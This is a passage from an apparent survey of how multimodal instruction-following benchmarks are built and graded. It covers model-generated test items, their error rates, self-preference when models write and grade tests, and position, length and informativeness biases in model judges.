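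| WorldBench, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0% |

Choi and colleagues removed questions that three older models had answered well, and Yin and colleagues revised each question until at least one leading model got it wrong. Because both teams selected for difficulty, neither score estimates how often a model fails on ordinary requests. Newer models would probably do better on both sets.

HAERAE-Vision also tests how much the wording of real requests matters. Forum users write things like "How do I remove this?" and rely on the picture for the rest. Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rewrite all 653 questions to include the missing details, and people checked the results. The rewritten version of this question asks about the metal fitting left behind after detaching a white ceiling hook. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6% on the rewritten questions, and the small GPT-5 Nano's score rose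 from 21.2% to 43.0%.

Benchmark authors usually write explicit questions, so their scores may well overstate how models cope with the vaguer questions users ask. Choi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of users' questions to vague wording rather than to the models' abilities. That conclusion is too strong, because the rewritten questions also supply information that a model would otherwise have to get from the picture. They name objects in it, and one gives the title of a video game that the user had only shown in a screenshot. A model that answers that rewritten question but not the original may have understood the request but failed to recognise the game.

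## Evaluation data generated by models and programs

Hand-written sets stay small because somebody has to write, describe and check every query. When Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA in 2023, they avoided most of that work by having a language model write the questions and reference answers. Many later benchmarks follow a similar process, in which people or programs turn the picture into text, a language model writes an instruction and an answer from that text, and filters or human reviewers remove bad items. This makes very large sets practical, and researchers can generate a new set when the old one leaks. But a mistake in the text can become a mistake in the test, and the model that writes the questions may also be one of the models being tested.

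### Questions written from captions in LLaVA-Bench

The text-only GPT-4 worked from COCO's captions and object boxes, with each box written as a category followed by four coordinates. The procedure had four steps:

1. Give GPT-4 the captions, the boxes and a few handwritten examples, and have it write a conversational question and one that needs complex reasoning. A third request, for a detailed description, comes from a list that GPT-4 drafted in advance.
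2. Have GPT-4 answer each question from the same text. This gives the reference answer.
3. Show the photograph and the question to the tested model and collect its answer.
4. Give GPT-4 the question, the text and both answers, and have it grade each answer from 1 to 10.

For the photograph of people loading luggage in a garage, GPT-4 generated a question about what challenges the people faced, and the answer that they had to fit all their luggage into the SUV. One of the human captions was nearly the same as this answer, so a model could have given much of the right answer by captioning the picture without using the question. This is a risk whenever questions are generated from captions, because the captions may also contain the answers.

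The resulting benchmark, LLaVA-Bench, has two parts, and GPT-4 wrote the questions for only one of them.

| | COCO part | "In the wild" part |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 30 photographs | 24 photographs, memes, paintings and sketches |
| Questions | 90, from the generation pipeline | 60, chosen by the researchers |
| Text given to GPT-4 | Existing captions and boxes | New, detailed descriptions prepared by hand |
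| LLaVA's relative score | 85.1% | 67.3% |

The relative score compares the model's grades with those of the reference answers:

relative score = 100 × (model's average grade ÷ reference's average grade)

Suppose the judge gives a model 7, 6 and 8 on three questions and gives the reference answers 8, 9 and 8. The totals are 21 and 25, so the relative score is 84%. If the reference answers had received 7 each, the same model would have scored 100%. The score therefore depends on how well GPT-4 did from the text alone, and it is not a percentage of correct answers.

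The score also can't fall to zero, because the lowest grade is 1. On the "in the wild" part, BLIP-2 scored 38.1% and OpenFlamingo, an early open model, scored 19.1%. OpenFlamingo's average grade was at most 1.91 out of 10, close to the minimum.

### Filters and human checks in SEED-Bench

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used generation to build *SEED-Bench*, a much larger set of 19,242 multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 12 skills it tests concern still images, and the other three concern actions in videos. They had no human descriptions of the images good enough to work from, so they used other models to extract the information. Two models wrote captions, others found objects and listed their attributes, another described each object in a short sentence, and a text-recognition system transcribed any writing.

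ChatGPT then used this material to write most of the questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. GPT-4 wrote the questions that required reasoning. The prompt warned that the extracted information might be inaccurate and told the model to write a question only if it was confident of the answer.

To remove questions that did not need the picture, the researchers gave the questions alone to three text-only models and deleted the 5.52% that all three got right. This filter was lenient, because it kept questions that two of the models could answer. It probably also deleted some good questions, since three models guessing independently would all be right about 1.6% of the time. Afterwards, text-only models scored between 26.75% and 28.50%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Two of them had also served as filters, which lowered their scores. Vicuna, which scored highest,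 would have scored about 32% with the deleted questions put back.

People then answered every remaining question from the picture or video. They discarded any question that had no correct option, had more than one, or could not be answered from what they saw. This step addresses errors in the extracted information, because a person looking at the picture can see that an object is missing. The paper does not report how many questions were removed at this step, so readers cannot tell how often the generation went wrong.

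SEED-Bench tests visual ability better than it tests instruction adherence. Li and colleagues treated the option the model was most likely to generate as its answer, as Dai and colleagues did on some of their datasets, so that scores would not depend on whether the model could follow an instruction to answer with a letter. Despite its large size, the benchmark also covers skills unevenly, with 4,649 questions about the location of objects but only 85 about reading text. Its successor, *SEED-Bench-2* (2023), has 24,371 questions covering 27 skills.

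### Tasks composed by a program

A program can avoid captions altogether by creating the pictures, the instruction and the answer together. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *IWISDM*, built a system that does this for sequences of images showing objects such as planes, chairs and boats. It works in three steps:

1. Build a task from simple operations, such as finding an object's location, comparing two locations, or joining two comparisons with "and" or "or".
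2. Choose the answer first, then work backwards to find objects and positions that make it correct.
3. Draw the images and assemble the instruction from a phrase attached to each operation.

One easy task shows four objects in turn, with a blank image in the middle. The model must report whether the third object appeared in the same place as the second, or the first in the same place as the fourth. The answer is correct by construction, so nobody has to check it, and the program that generates these tasks can produce as many as researchers need.

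Lei and colleagues made three benchmarks of increasing complexity.

| Complexity | Logic | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One "and" or "or" | True or false |
| Medium | One "and" or "or", plus an "if … then … else" | True or false |
| High | One or two uses of "and" or "or", plus an "if … then … else" | True or false, or a property such as "planes" |

Six people answered 150 of these tasks and got between 78% and 98% right, depending on the level. All five models, tested in early 2024, did far worse. GPT-4V was generally the best, but it led the other models by much less than it trailed people. Current models are much more capable, so the size of the gap between models and people is out of date.

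The more lasting contribution is a control for visual ability. Lei and colleagues also asked about single images, and the models recognised object categories well in them. The models' poor results when comparing categories across several images are therefore unlikely to come from failing to recognise the objects. This conclusion does not extend to locations, since tasks that involved only locations were the hardest for almost every model.

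Even so, a wrong answer might reflect an error in memory or logic rather than a failure to follow the instruction. Replies were also capped at five to eight tokens, so a model that began with an explanation could have run out of space before answering. Only GPT-4V and Gemini Pro clearly did worse as complexity increased, so greater complexity did not consistently mean greater difficulty.

The main weakness of program-generated instructions is their lack of realism. They read like "category of object 1 equals category of object 2?", and no set of logical operations can produce a request for a catchy song title. Language models can generate a wider range of requests, but without the certainty about the answer that programs provide.

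### Errors inherited from captions and detectors

A language model that writes about a picture from text can add things the picture does not show. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, looked for such errors in LLaVA's training samples, which came from the same pipeline as the COCO part of its benchmark. They found that 28.1% of sentences mentioned an absent object, 36.0% gave a wrong relation between objects, and 33.7% gave a wrong attribute. In one picture, people were sitting and watching, but the generated text described them as gathering to fly kites.

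These rates are estimates, because Yu and colleagues used an object detector and an image-text matching model to find the errors. To reduce the errors, they turned each detail into a question, asked several multimodal models, and removed the detail if the answers did not support it. This cut the rate for absent objects to 8.3%, though wrong relations remained in 20.7% of sentences. The figures before and after come from the same kind of automatic measure, so they are better evidence of improvement than of how many errors were left.

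Another option is to let the model that writes the questions see the image. *To See is to Believe* (2023) shows incorrect question-answer pairs from LLaVA's data and uses GPT-4V, which accepts images, to write new pairs. These no longer depend on captions, but they can still contain GPT-4V's own visual mistakes. *MMBench-Live* (2026) instead checks answers with a verifier that never sees the image. The verifier works out the answer from the text output of visual tools, so it cannot simply repeat the question writer's guess about what the image shows, but it does depend on those tools.

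Those tools make mistakes too. *How Well Do Vision–Language Models Understand Cities?* (2025) had people check 500 generated question-answer pairs about street photographs. The information from object detection was right in 88% of cases, and most errors came from counting objects that people could not see. The checkers were lenient about counts, accepting three cars if roughly three were visible.

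*AutoBench-V* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) started with a written description and had an image generator draw it. A multimodal model then answered simple questions about the image, such as whether it contained a wooden chair, and the generator redrew images with too many errors. People later judged whether the final questions and reference answers matched, and found that they did for 95.20% of easy items, 88.13% of medium ones and 84.55% of hard ones.

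The rise in errors with difficulty is a problem because hard questions best separate good models from one another. Part of the rise may come from the check, which required a perfect score for easy images but only 80% for the others. On the hard items, a model that made no mistakes could still lose about 15 points. Of these safeguards, human review of every item seems most likely to catch inherited errors, because the reviewer has both the picture and the question.

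### Blind spots and familiar questions

Human review is much less useful for finding gaps in what a test covers than for removing bad questions, because reviewers rarely notice that a good question is missing. COCO's captions and bounding boxes leave out minor details, so GPT-4 had little basis for asking about a scratch on a suitcase, even if a user might want to know about it.

Asking for variety in the prompt may not be enough to fix this. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts for a translation test and to vary the topic, length and style. In the two languages they examined most closely, Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. All three models used a narrower vocabulary than human writers. The models produced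 more varied text in languages they handled well, so Bemba and Aymara are a severe case.

*MMBench-Live* uses several question writers, which is a reasonable way to widen the range of questions. But it also uses models to compare candidate questions and choose the best, which could narrow the range again if those models share the same preferences. The "in the wild" part of LLaVA-Bench addresses the problem more directly, because people chose the pictures and questions.

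It also helps address another objection, that LLaVA had trained on questions very like those in the COCO part. LLaVA scored almost 18 points lower on the "in the wild" part, but the questions there were meant to be harder, so familiarity need not explain the whole drop. Comparing two versions of LLaVA on the COCO part is more informative. Liu and colleagues trained one only on conversations and the other on all three kinds of data.

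| Kind of test question | Trained on conversations only | Trained on all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Detailed description | 59.8% | 75.3% |
| Complex reasoning | 84.9% | 96.5% |

Scores rose most on the two kinds of question that the first version had not been trained on. The model may have learned to describe and reason better, or it may have learned what GPT-4's descriptions and explanations look like. A test built with the same pipeline cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

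In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao and colleagues use one pipeline to make both the training set and the benchmark, with the same categories of constraint in each. Improvement on that benchmark shows that the training worked for those constraints, but only a test from another source can show whether it carries over to others.

### The same models writing, answering and grading

GPT-4 wrote the COCO questions in LLaVA-Bench, answered them, and graded other models' answers. It also wrote LLaVA's training data. The test could therefore reward a model for resembling GPT-4 as well as for answering correctly.

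On the "in the wild" part of LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA beat BLIP-2 by 67.3% to 38.1%. On SEED-Bench, which was built partly from BLIP-2's captions, BLIP-2 won by 46.35% to 33.52%. Each model won on the test more closely linked to it. The difference in format could also explain the reversal, since LLaVA-Bench rewards full answers and SEED-Bench compares the likelihood of short options.

Controlled experiments with text-only tests give stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues had each of three models write a translation test, translate the texts and grade all the translations. Every model ranked itself first on average across four languages. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

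| Model | Wrote the test, independent grading | Wrote and graded the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

An independent grader therefore removes only some of the bias. Selecting more varied texts reduced it further, by different amounts for different models. Xu and colleagues also consider leading models reliable for testing much weaker ones, because the bias is then small compared with the real difference in ability.

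*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) investigates why models do better on tests they generated themselves. It compares results on mathematics and language understanding tests generated by seven models with results on human-made tests. The models' advantage on their own tests equalled about 10% of the average model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Wrong reference answers accounted for 67% of this advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Familiar subjects and familiar wording explained the rest.

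The reason is that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, *a* the model's accuracy on the other questions, and *r* the share of the wrong reference answers that the model reproduces. Then:

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *re*

A model that wrote the reference answers can outscore a more accurate model by repeating its own mistakes. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong. The model that wrote them is right on 80% of the other questions and repeats 80% of its mistakes, so it scores 72 + 8 = 80%. A better model is right on 85% of the other questions but makes only 10% of the same mistakes, so it scores 76.5 + 1 = 77.5%.

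Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by having the models share ideas for questions, reword each other's questions and compare answers before settling on a reference answer. They also gave less weight to tests whose results disagreed with the combined results. The average correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. This is good evidence for using several generators, at least for text, but comparing answers won't reveal a mistake that all the generators make.

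Bao and colleagues applied a similar idea to images by choosing at random among GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each time they needed a question. These three models took the top three places among the nine tested. They may have been the best, and Qwen2-VL was only a quarter of a point behind the third, but the design cannot rule out that writing the questions gave all three an advantage. Testing models on questions they helped write remains common in 2026. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, Yeo and Kim (2026) used GPT-5 models to write and grade a benchmark that also tests GPT-5 models, though a human reviewer removed 11.3% of the items that had passed the automatic filters.

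### Instructions that nobody could follow

A model that writes instructions can also combine constraints that conflict, such as naming every object in a crowded kitchen and using only one word. Such an item lowers every model's score without measuring how well any of them follows instructions. Xiao and colleagues reduce the risk by telling the language model to choose compatible constraints, then using programs to verify the finished items. Programs work well for checking constraints such as word counts, but a program that checks only the form of an answer would miss an instruction to describe a dog that isn't in the picture.

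Human reviewers can catch problems that automatic checks miss. *SciMIF* (2026) added constraints to existing scientific questions and automatically checked that each constraint appeared in the new wording and that the original reference answer was still valid. Two people then read every item for contradictions and unnatural wording. They revised 884 items that had passed the automatic checks and discarded any they could not repair.

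*VCIFBench* (2026), which tests instructions about videos, deliberately includes some impossible instructions. It keeps them in a separate set, Conflict-100, and leaves them out of the main score, so researchers can study how a model handles a conflict separately from how well it follows workable instructions. The model receives no hint that anything is wrong with the impossible instructions.

### How often generated items are wrong

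Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 report the results of human checks on their data, but the standards differ widely. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) checked whether objects were present or absent as labelled. *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering* (2025) checked facts in generated questions that need outside knowledge. *Less Is More* (2026) checked questions that were supposed to require an image and two product manuals.

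| Source | Sample | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| *PVFH-Bench* | 200 test items | 95.3% of labels for objects present, 99.1% for objects absent |
| *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts* | About 6,800 questions | 98.4% factually valid |
| *Less Is More* | 50 questions | 80% answerable, 52% correctly tied to the image, 46% in need of both manuals |

The low figures in *Less Is More* are the most useful for judging automatic filters. GPT-4o had judged that all 885 questions in the final set needed both manuals, but the human reviewer agreed for fewer than half of the 50 sampled. Part of the difference is that the reviewer applied a stricter definition. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for the share of questions correctly tied to the image is wide, from 39% to 65%, but even 65% would be poor for a test of multimodal models.

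The 98.4% is also less reassuring than it looks, because an error rate means little unless readers know what counted as an error. Most of the questions in that audit were factually valid but unsuitable for the test, usually because they had more than one right answer or could be answered without the image. The researchers kept these for training and used only questions that passed a stricter selection for the test.

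Generated data should also be judged by the same standard as any other data. *DatBench* (2026) found that, in the worst case, 42% of the items in an existing evaluation set for multimodal models were mislabelled or ambiguous. A generated set with a published error rate of 5% may well be more trustworthy than an older set that nobody has checked.

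## Grading open answers with a model as judge

A request for a song title or a recipe has too many good answers for a program to match against a list. Having people grade every new model's answers is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks with open answers use a model as the judge. The scores then depend on the judge's biases as well as the answers.

### Scores, choices and checklists

A judge model can score one answer, choose between two answers, or check an answer against each requirement on a list. LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet use scores, VisIT-Bench compares pairs of answers, and HAERAE-Vision uses a checklist.

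Pairwise comparisons and single scores don't show which instructions an answer followed. Suppose a user shows a model a photo of a banana and asks for the name of the fruit in one word, in capitals. The judge has to choose between "The fruit on the table is a banana" and "It looks like a lemon to me". The first should win, but the result doesn't show that both answers broke both formatting constraints. A score of 6 out of 10 wouldn't show it either. For the first answer, a checklist would record that the fruit was right, but that the answer was too long and not in capitals. However, errors accumulate over the items on a checklist. If a judge is right about each of five requirements 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for only 77% of answers.

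How well a judge performs also depends on whether it compares answers directly or scores them separately. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash on pairs of generated images. The model agreed with people on 70.8% of pairs when it compared the two images directly, but on only 36.6% when it scored each one alone. The paper also reports 62.1% for separate scoring, probably excluding ties, which would mean that about 40% of the pairs received equal scores. A judge can also contradict itself by scoring one answer higher and then choosing the other. *FairJudge* (2026) describes this as a common problem that few researchers have studied.

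### VisIT-Bench's comparison with human votes

Some judge models grade without the picture, which works well when the right answer is short. In *HallusionBench* (2023), a text-only GPT-4 received the question, the right answer and the model's reply, and returned "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". For an open request, a judge without the picture needs a description of it, and VisIT-Bench uses captions that people wrote with each instruction in mind.

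Bitton and colleagues tested this approach on 690 pairs of model answers, with five human votes on each pair. GPT-4 read the caption, the instruction and both answers, reasoned step by step, and named the better answer. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. The researchers compared GPT-4 with five metrics that measure how closely an answer resembles the reference answer, and with a rule that always picks the longer answer. All five voters agreed on 336 pairs, and the table shows how often GPT-4, the three best metrics and the length rule matched their choice.

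| Method | Agreement with a unanimous human vote |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% |
| BERTScore, which compares word vectors | 80% |
| METEOR, which compares wording | 78% |
| ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences | 70% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 60% |

The margin of error on the 93% is about three points, so GPT-4's lead is not due to chance. But the 93% comes from the easier half of the pairs. The votes split four to one on another 200 pairs and three to two on the remaining 154, so on those 154 the average voter agrees with the majority only 60% of the time. GPT-4 also declared a tie in 10 to 15% of cases, although the prompt strongly encouraged it to choose, and the researchers then picked an answer at random. Giving GPT-4 the reference answer made its results slightly worse.

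Bitton and colleagues also saw signs that GPT-4 favoured answers like its own. The reference answers came from GPT-4, and most models beat them less often when GPT-4 was the judge.

| Model | Beat the reference, human votes | Beat the reference, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 27.4% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA | 26.2% | 18.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.7% | 3.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4% | 14.1% |
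| PandaGPT | 10.5% | 2.7% |

The paper warns that models trained on GPT-4's output could have an unfair advantage when GPT-4 is the judge. The concern is reasonable, but the table is weak evidence for it. Two of the six models did slightly better with GPT-4 as the judge than with human voters. The human voters also had to choose even when they saw no difference between the answers, which pulls their percentages towards 50%.

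### What a description leaves out

A judge that reads a description instead of the image can't check details that the description omits. The VisIT-Bench caption for the jeep quotes the advice on the wheel cover, so GPT-4 can check whether a song title uses it. If an answer also mentions the jeep's colour, GPT-4 can't check whether the colour is right.

GAVIE uses much denser descriptions. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 captions and positions for the regions of each picture, typically 21, from Visual Genome, an existing collection of annotated images. These captions don't cover facial expressions, so the researchers removed instructions about them, and the benchmark can't measure how well models recognize facial expressions.

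GAVIE's main contribution is to score answers separately, from 0 to 10, on accuracy (whether the answer fits the image) and relevancy (whether it directly follows the instruction). This is close to separating visual ability from instruction adherence.

| Model | Accuracy | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl, trained on the paper's data | 6.58 | 8.46 |
| InstructBLIP | 5.93 | 7.34 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 4.84 | 6.35 |
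| LLaVA | 4.36 | 6.11 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.14 | 5.81 |
| Multimodal-GPT | 0.91 | 1.79 |

The accuracy and relevancy scores put the six models in the same order. The better models may have been better at both, but GPT-4 may also have marked inaccurate answers down for relevancy. InstructBLIP's results on misleading instructions fit the second explanation. When the instruction mentioned something absent from the picture, the model scored 5.50 for accuracy and 7.22 for relevancy. When the instruction gave a real object the wrong attributes, such as the wrong colour of clothes, both scores fell, to 2.18 and 2.73. But it is unclear what following an instruction with a false premise would mean, so these items are a poor test of whether the scores are independent.

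Three experts also graded the answers from 1 to 4. All three ranked the newly trained model first, InstructBLIP second and Multimodal-GPT last, which matches GAVIE's ranking. However, each expert gave one overall grade, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4 separates accuracy from relevancy.

The evidence on stability is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues ran GAVIE five times and report standard deviations from 0.65 to 2.46. They also say each answer's scores stayed within one of four bands, such as 6 to 8. Five scores between 6 and 8 can't have a standard deviation above about 1.1, so the larger figures probably include differences between answers as well as between runs.

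### Judges that see the picture but hardly use it

Giving the judge the image should remove these gaps, but the judge may misread it, or the image may barely affect the verdict. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested six judges with and without the image on two sets of answer pairs labelled with human preferences. On the first set, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. The image did not raise any judge's agreement by more than about four percentage points on either set.

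Zou and colleagues trace this to a preference for the more informative answer, the one with more explanation, facts or context. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly said that the name wasn't visible, while the other invented a name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

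GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs in which they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of those in which they preferred the less informative one, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. People preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs, so the overall figure hid the problem. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, GPT-4o would agree with people about 56% of the time.

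GPT-4o had also been used to decide which answers were more informative, which could exaggerate its own gap of 59 points. But this can't fully explain the gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 40.6 points on the same pairs. Length can't fully explain it either, because GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points when the two answers were about equally long.

Model judges' preference for more informative answers is a particular problem when testing instruction adherence. If a user asks for one word, the more informative answer usually breaks that constraint. Common judging prompts make this worse by listing depth and level of detail among the criteria.

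Zou and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge correct both answers against the picture, merge them into one text, and compare the originals with that text. This raised GPT-4o's overall agreement to 75.8%, but its agreement on the difficult group to only 45.3%, and it takes about twice as long. A simpler method, in which the judge first wrote its own answer, lowered overall agreement slightly because the judge rejected true details that its answer had left out.

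### Order, length, family and counting

Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (72%). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (59%), which could easily be chance. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs of text answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases, and Llama3-8B in 76.2%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the verdict stayed the same after the order was reversed in an average of only 64.8% of comparisons.

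Newer and stronger models are more consistent. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests judges on answers about long videos. When the two answers swap positions, a consistent judge should choose the opposite position. Qwen-3.8-Max chose the same position both times in 14.8% of cases, Gemini-3.7-Flash in 21.6%, and the smaller Gemma-4-26B in 49.1%. Gemma may have been guessing, since a judge choosing at random would pick the same position half the time. *PlaylistEval* treats Gemma's figure as position bias, but a judge that always chose the first answer would pick the same position every time. Running both orders cancels out a preference for one position, but it doesn't make guesses more accurate.

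Length bias is harder to assess, because people often prefer longer answers too. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%, a difference of only about five points. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested length against correctness in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*. Their benchmark, M-JudgeBench, pairs right answers with wrong ones of very different lengths.

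| Judge | Chose the right answer when it was shorter | Chose the right answer when it was longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 47.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% |

A judge that ignored length would score about the same on both kinds of pair if they are equally difficult. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured long answers and Qwen3-VL-4B favoured short ones, so a length correction that improves one judge could make another worse.

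M-JudgeBench also has a more extreme test, in which the right answer is only a line such as "Final Answer: X" and the wrong one contains a full chain of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer 23.3% of the time, GPT-5 20.6% and GPT-4.1 4.4%. These figures probably overstate length bias, because a judge that can't solve a question has little reason to trust a bare answer over a detailed one. Chen and colleagues used questions for which none of their answer-writing models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, had produced a correct chain of reasoning.

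*PRIMEAPE* also measured whether judges prefer answers from their own model or a related one. It found such a preference, ranging from 5.2 to 11.0 points, in nine of twelve pairings of judge and answering model. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers from an early version of GPT-4. But GPT-4o-mini disfavoured answers from that early GPT-4 by 7.0 points while favouring its own by 10.0, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. Model family therefore only imperfectly predicts which answers a judge will favour.

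Judges can also miscount words or letters, because language models process text as tokens, which don't correspond neatly to either. A judge can easily pass a 54-word answer to a request for 50 words. M-JudgeBench tests whether judges notice small slips, such as a misspelling or a miscopied symbol, in otherwise similar answers, though it doesn't test counting. GPT-4o chose the clean version in 70.2% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 83.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92.5%, where guessing would give 50%. GLM-4.5V improved from 68.3% to 99.2% when it reasoned first, so the weakness may largely disappear in models that check their work. A short program still counts words exactly and costs almost nothing to run, and benchmarks such as MM-IFEval use programs for some constraints and a judge for others.

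### How often judges pick the better answer

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. For long answers, three people judged each item, with instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. This instruction and other revisions to the guidelines raised the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%.

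The best judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the better answer in 72% of pairs. They reached about 86% on short visual questions, where a judge that can answer the question can pick the right option. But no judge exceeded 63.5% on the correctness of long, general answers, some of which responded to instructions from VisIT-Bench.

That is far below the 93% that Bitton and colleagues found in 2023, even though the judges were newer. The 93% covers only pairs of answers on which five people agreed, from models that differed widely in quality, and GPT-4 was given a caption written for each instruction. Yasunaga and colleagues used answers from stronger models, whose mistakes are probably subtler, and the judges had to find those mistakes by looking at the picture themselves. A judge's accuracy on one set of answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and a judge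 that worked well when a benchmark appeared may do worse as the tested models improve.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) has 4,000 pairs. Three of its four tasks involve generated images, but the reasoning task includes pairs of written answers, which are closer to following instructions about a picture.

| Judge | Average over four tasks | Two written answers, one of them wrong |
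|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 56.5% |

People agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. The comparison somewhat understates how well the models judge, because Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which nearly all of nine judge models agreed in the three tasks with generated images. Still, the differences between judges are large. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating leading models, and the results support that conclusion. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than Gemini 3 Pro, but a benchmark benefits only if it switches to one of them as its judge.

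Asking the same judge several times helps little. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 71.3% to 72.5%, the largest gain of any judge, so most of its mistakes must be consistent. Repeated grading, as in MM-Vet, makes a score steadier but doesn't remove the judge's bias.

An imperfect judge can still be useful. GPT-4o's accuracy on a reasoning benchmark rose from 32% to 45% when GPT-5 chose the best of its eight answers to each question. Across several benchmarks, judges that did better on the paper's pairs also tended to choose better answers.

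### Ranking models and judging single answers

A validation study may test whether a judge ranks models in the same order as people do, or whether it grades individual answers correctly. A judge can get the ranking right and still misgrade many answers. Suppose three models answer 80%, 60% and 40% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. It would score the models at 64%, 58% and 52%, which keeps them in the correct order despite the grading errors.

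| Model | Truly correct | Accepted by the judge | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 68% |
| B | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| C | 40% | 52% | 64% |

The judge ranks the models perfectly but is wrong about roughly a third of the answers. The formula for matched scores explains why. With *c* again the share of correct answers, *m* the share of those rejected and *f* the share of wrong answers accepted, it becomes:

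score = *f* + *c*(1 − *m* − *f*)

As long as *m* and *f* are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a better model gets a higher expected score, but the gaps between models shrink, here from 20 points to 6. Separating A from B would take about 40 questions per model with perfect grading and about 500 with this judge.

The ranking fails when the judge's error rates differ between models. If B writes long, confident answers and the judge accepts 70% of its wrong ones, B scores 70% and overtakes A. A bias towards length or model family can therefore distort a leaderboard more than a larger amount of random error.

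VisIT-Bench provides evidence on both single comparisons and system rankings. The 93% figure is for single comparisons. Bitton and colleagues also report that GPT-4 ranked seven systems exactly as people did, though their September 2023 leaderboard, which used many more comparisons, differs slightly by placing mPLUG-Owl ahead of LLaMA-Adapter-v2. The agreement is still close, but the systems varied so much in quality that even a mediocre judge might have ranked most of them correctly. GAVIE's comparison with experts addresses only rankings, while *Multimodal RewardBench* and its successor test single comparisons.

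Both kinds of study also depend on whose opinions count as correct. *Jury Duty* (2026) points out that researchers mostly compare judges with combined human verdicts without saying which population the raters represent. A judge could closely match the average rater and still be wrong for users with other expectations.

A judge that ranks models correctly is enough for choosing between them. Measuring how often a model fails, or catching individual failures, requires a judge that is right about single answers. Overall agreement with people can be misleading if failures are rare. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash as judges of whether answers were safe. One prompt shows banknotes and says that the user is going to print a million of them. People rated about 11% of the answers to prompts with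 images as unsafe, so a judge that called every answer safe would agree with them about 89% of the time and catch none of the unsafe answers. Giving the judges a reference answer improved their agreement with people, but they still missed many of the unsafe answers.

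## Benchmarks built from explicit constraints

Some benchmarks write specific requirements into each instruction and check them one at a time, instead of grading the answer as a whole. Two people should agree on whether a caption has fewer than 60 words, even though they might disagree about whether it is good.

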